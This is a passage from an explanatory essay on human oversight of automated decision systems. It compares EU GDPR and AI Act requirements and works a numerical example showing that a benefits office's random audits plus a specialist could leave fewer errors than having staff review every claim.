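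*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers employers a checklist covering whether more than one person oversees each case, whether overseers can adjust rankings, and whether the system's developers learn from the overseers' disagreements. The paper also suggests reducing overreliance by showing several possible outputs instead of one. Shi and colleagues' results for showing people the top three answers are not encouraging, but the researchers did not test showing only one, which may be worse.

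Organisations also have to show that oversight took place. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the duty to keep records without showing that effective oversight was possible. For instance, a log entry reading "approved, 14:02" proves that someone clicked a button, but not that they had the claimant's documents in front of them.

### Checking each decision or checking the system

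*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes between the human roles in two EU laws. Article 22 of the GDPR, on its natural reading, requires a person to take part in the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires an overseer who can intervene but need not take part in every decision, which may protect people better.

For example, a benefits office might handle 10,000 claims a year with a system that decides 95% of them correctly, which leaves 500 errors. If 200 of those errors were among the 500 claims made by self-employed people, the system would be wrong on 40% of their claims and about 3% of everyone else's.

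Suppose the office first has staff review every claim for ten minutes. They correct 30% of the system's errors, or 150, but wrongly override 4% of its correct decisions, which adds 380 new errors.

The office could instead have auditors spend three hours on each of 400 randomly chosen claims, enough time to collect documents and find the right answer. The sample would include about 20 self-employed claimants, and the system would have been wrong about roughly eight of them. At the error rate for everyone else, auditors would expect fewer than one error among 20 claimants. The office could then send all self-employed claims to a specialist who is right 85% of the time and takes an hour per claim.

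| Arrangement | Errors in 10,000 claims | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 500 | 0 |
| Staff review every claim | 730 | 1,667 |
| Yearly audit, with a specialist for self-employed claims | 375 | 1,700 |

The audit takes almost the same amount of work as reviewing every claim but leaves about half as many errors. The specialist is less accurate than the system is overall, but much more accurate than it is on these claims. The auditors do not need to be better than the system at making quick judgements from the same file, because they are not doing that task.

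The audit would not catch every error. If the system failed a group of only 20 claimants a year, a sample of 400 would probably include one of them or none. The 300 errors among other claimants would also remain, and some of those people would not get money they were owed. Appeals could correct some of these errors, and auditors could use repeated complaints from the same kind of claimant to decide where to look next.

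The law may push the office back towards reviewing every claim, because the GDPR restricts important decisions made solely by a machine. Green notes that under some official guidance, a decision counts as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. But a perfect reviewer would agree with this system 95% of the time, and with a better system even more often, so pressure to disagree would make her work worse.

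A hiring system would be harder to audit. The benefits auditors can find out whether a claimant met the rules, but an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. The employer could find out by hiring a few low-scoring applicants at random, though this would be expensive. It would also have to decide what a good employee is. A system trained on managers' past ratings might predict those ratings better than any recruiter could, and in doing so reproduce the managers' prejudices.
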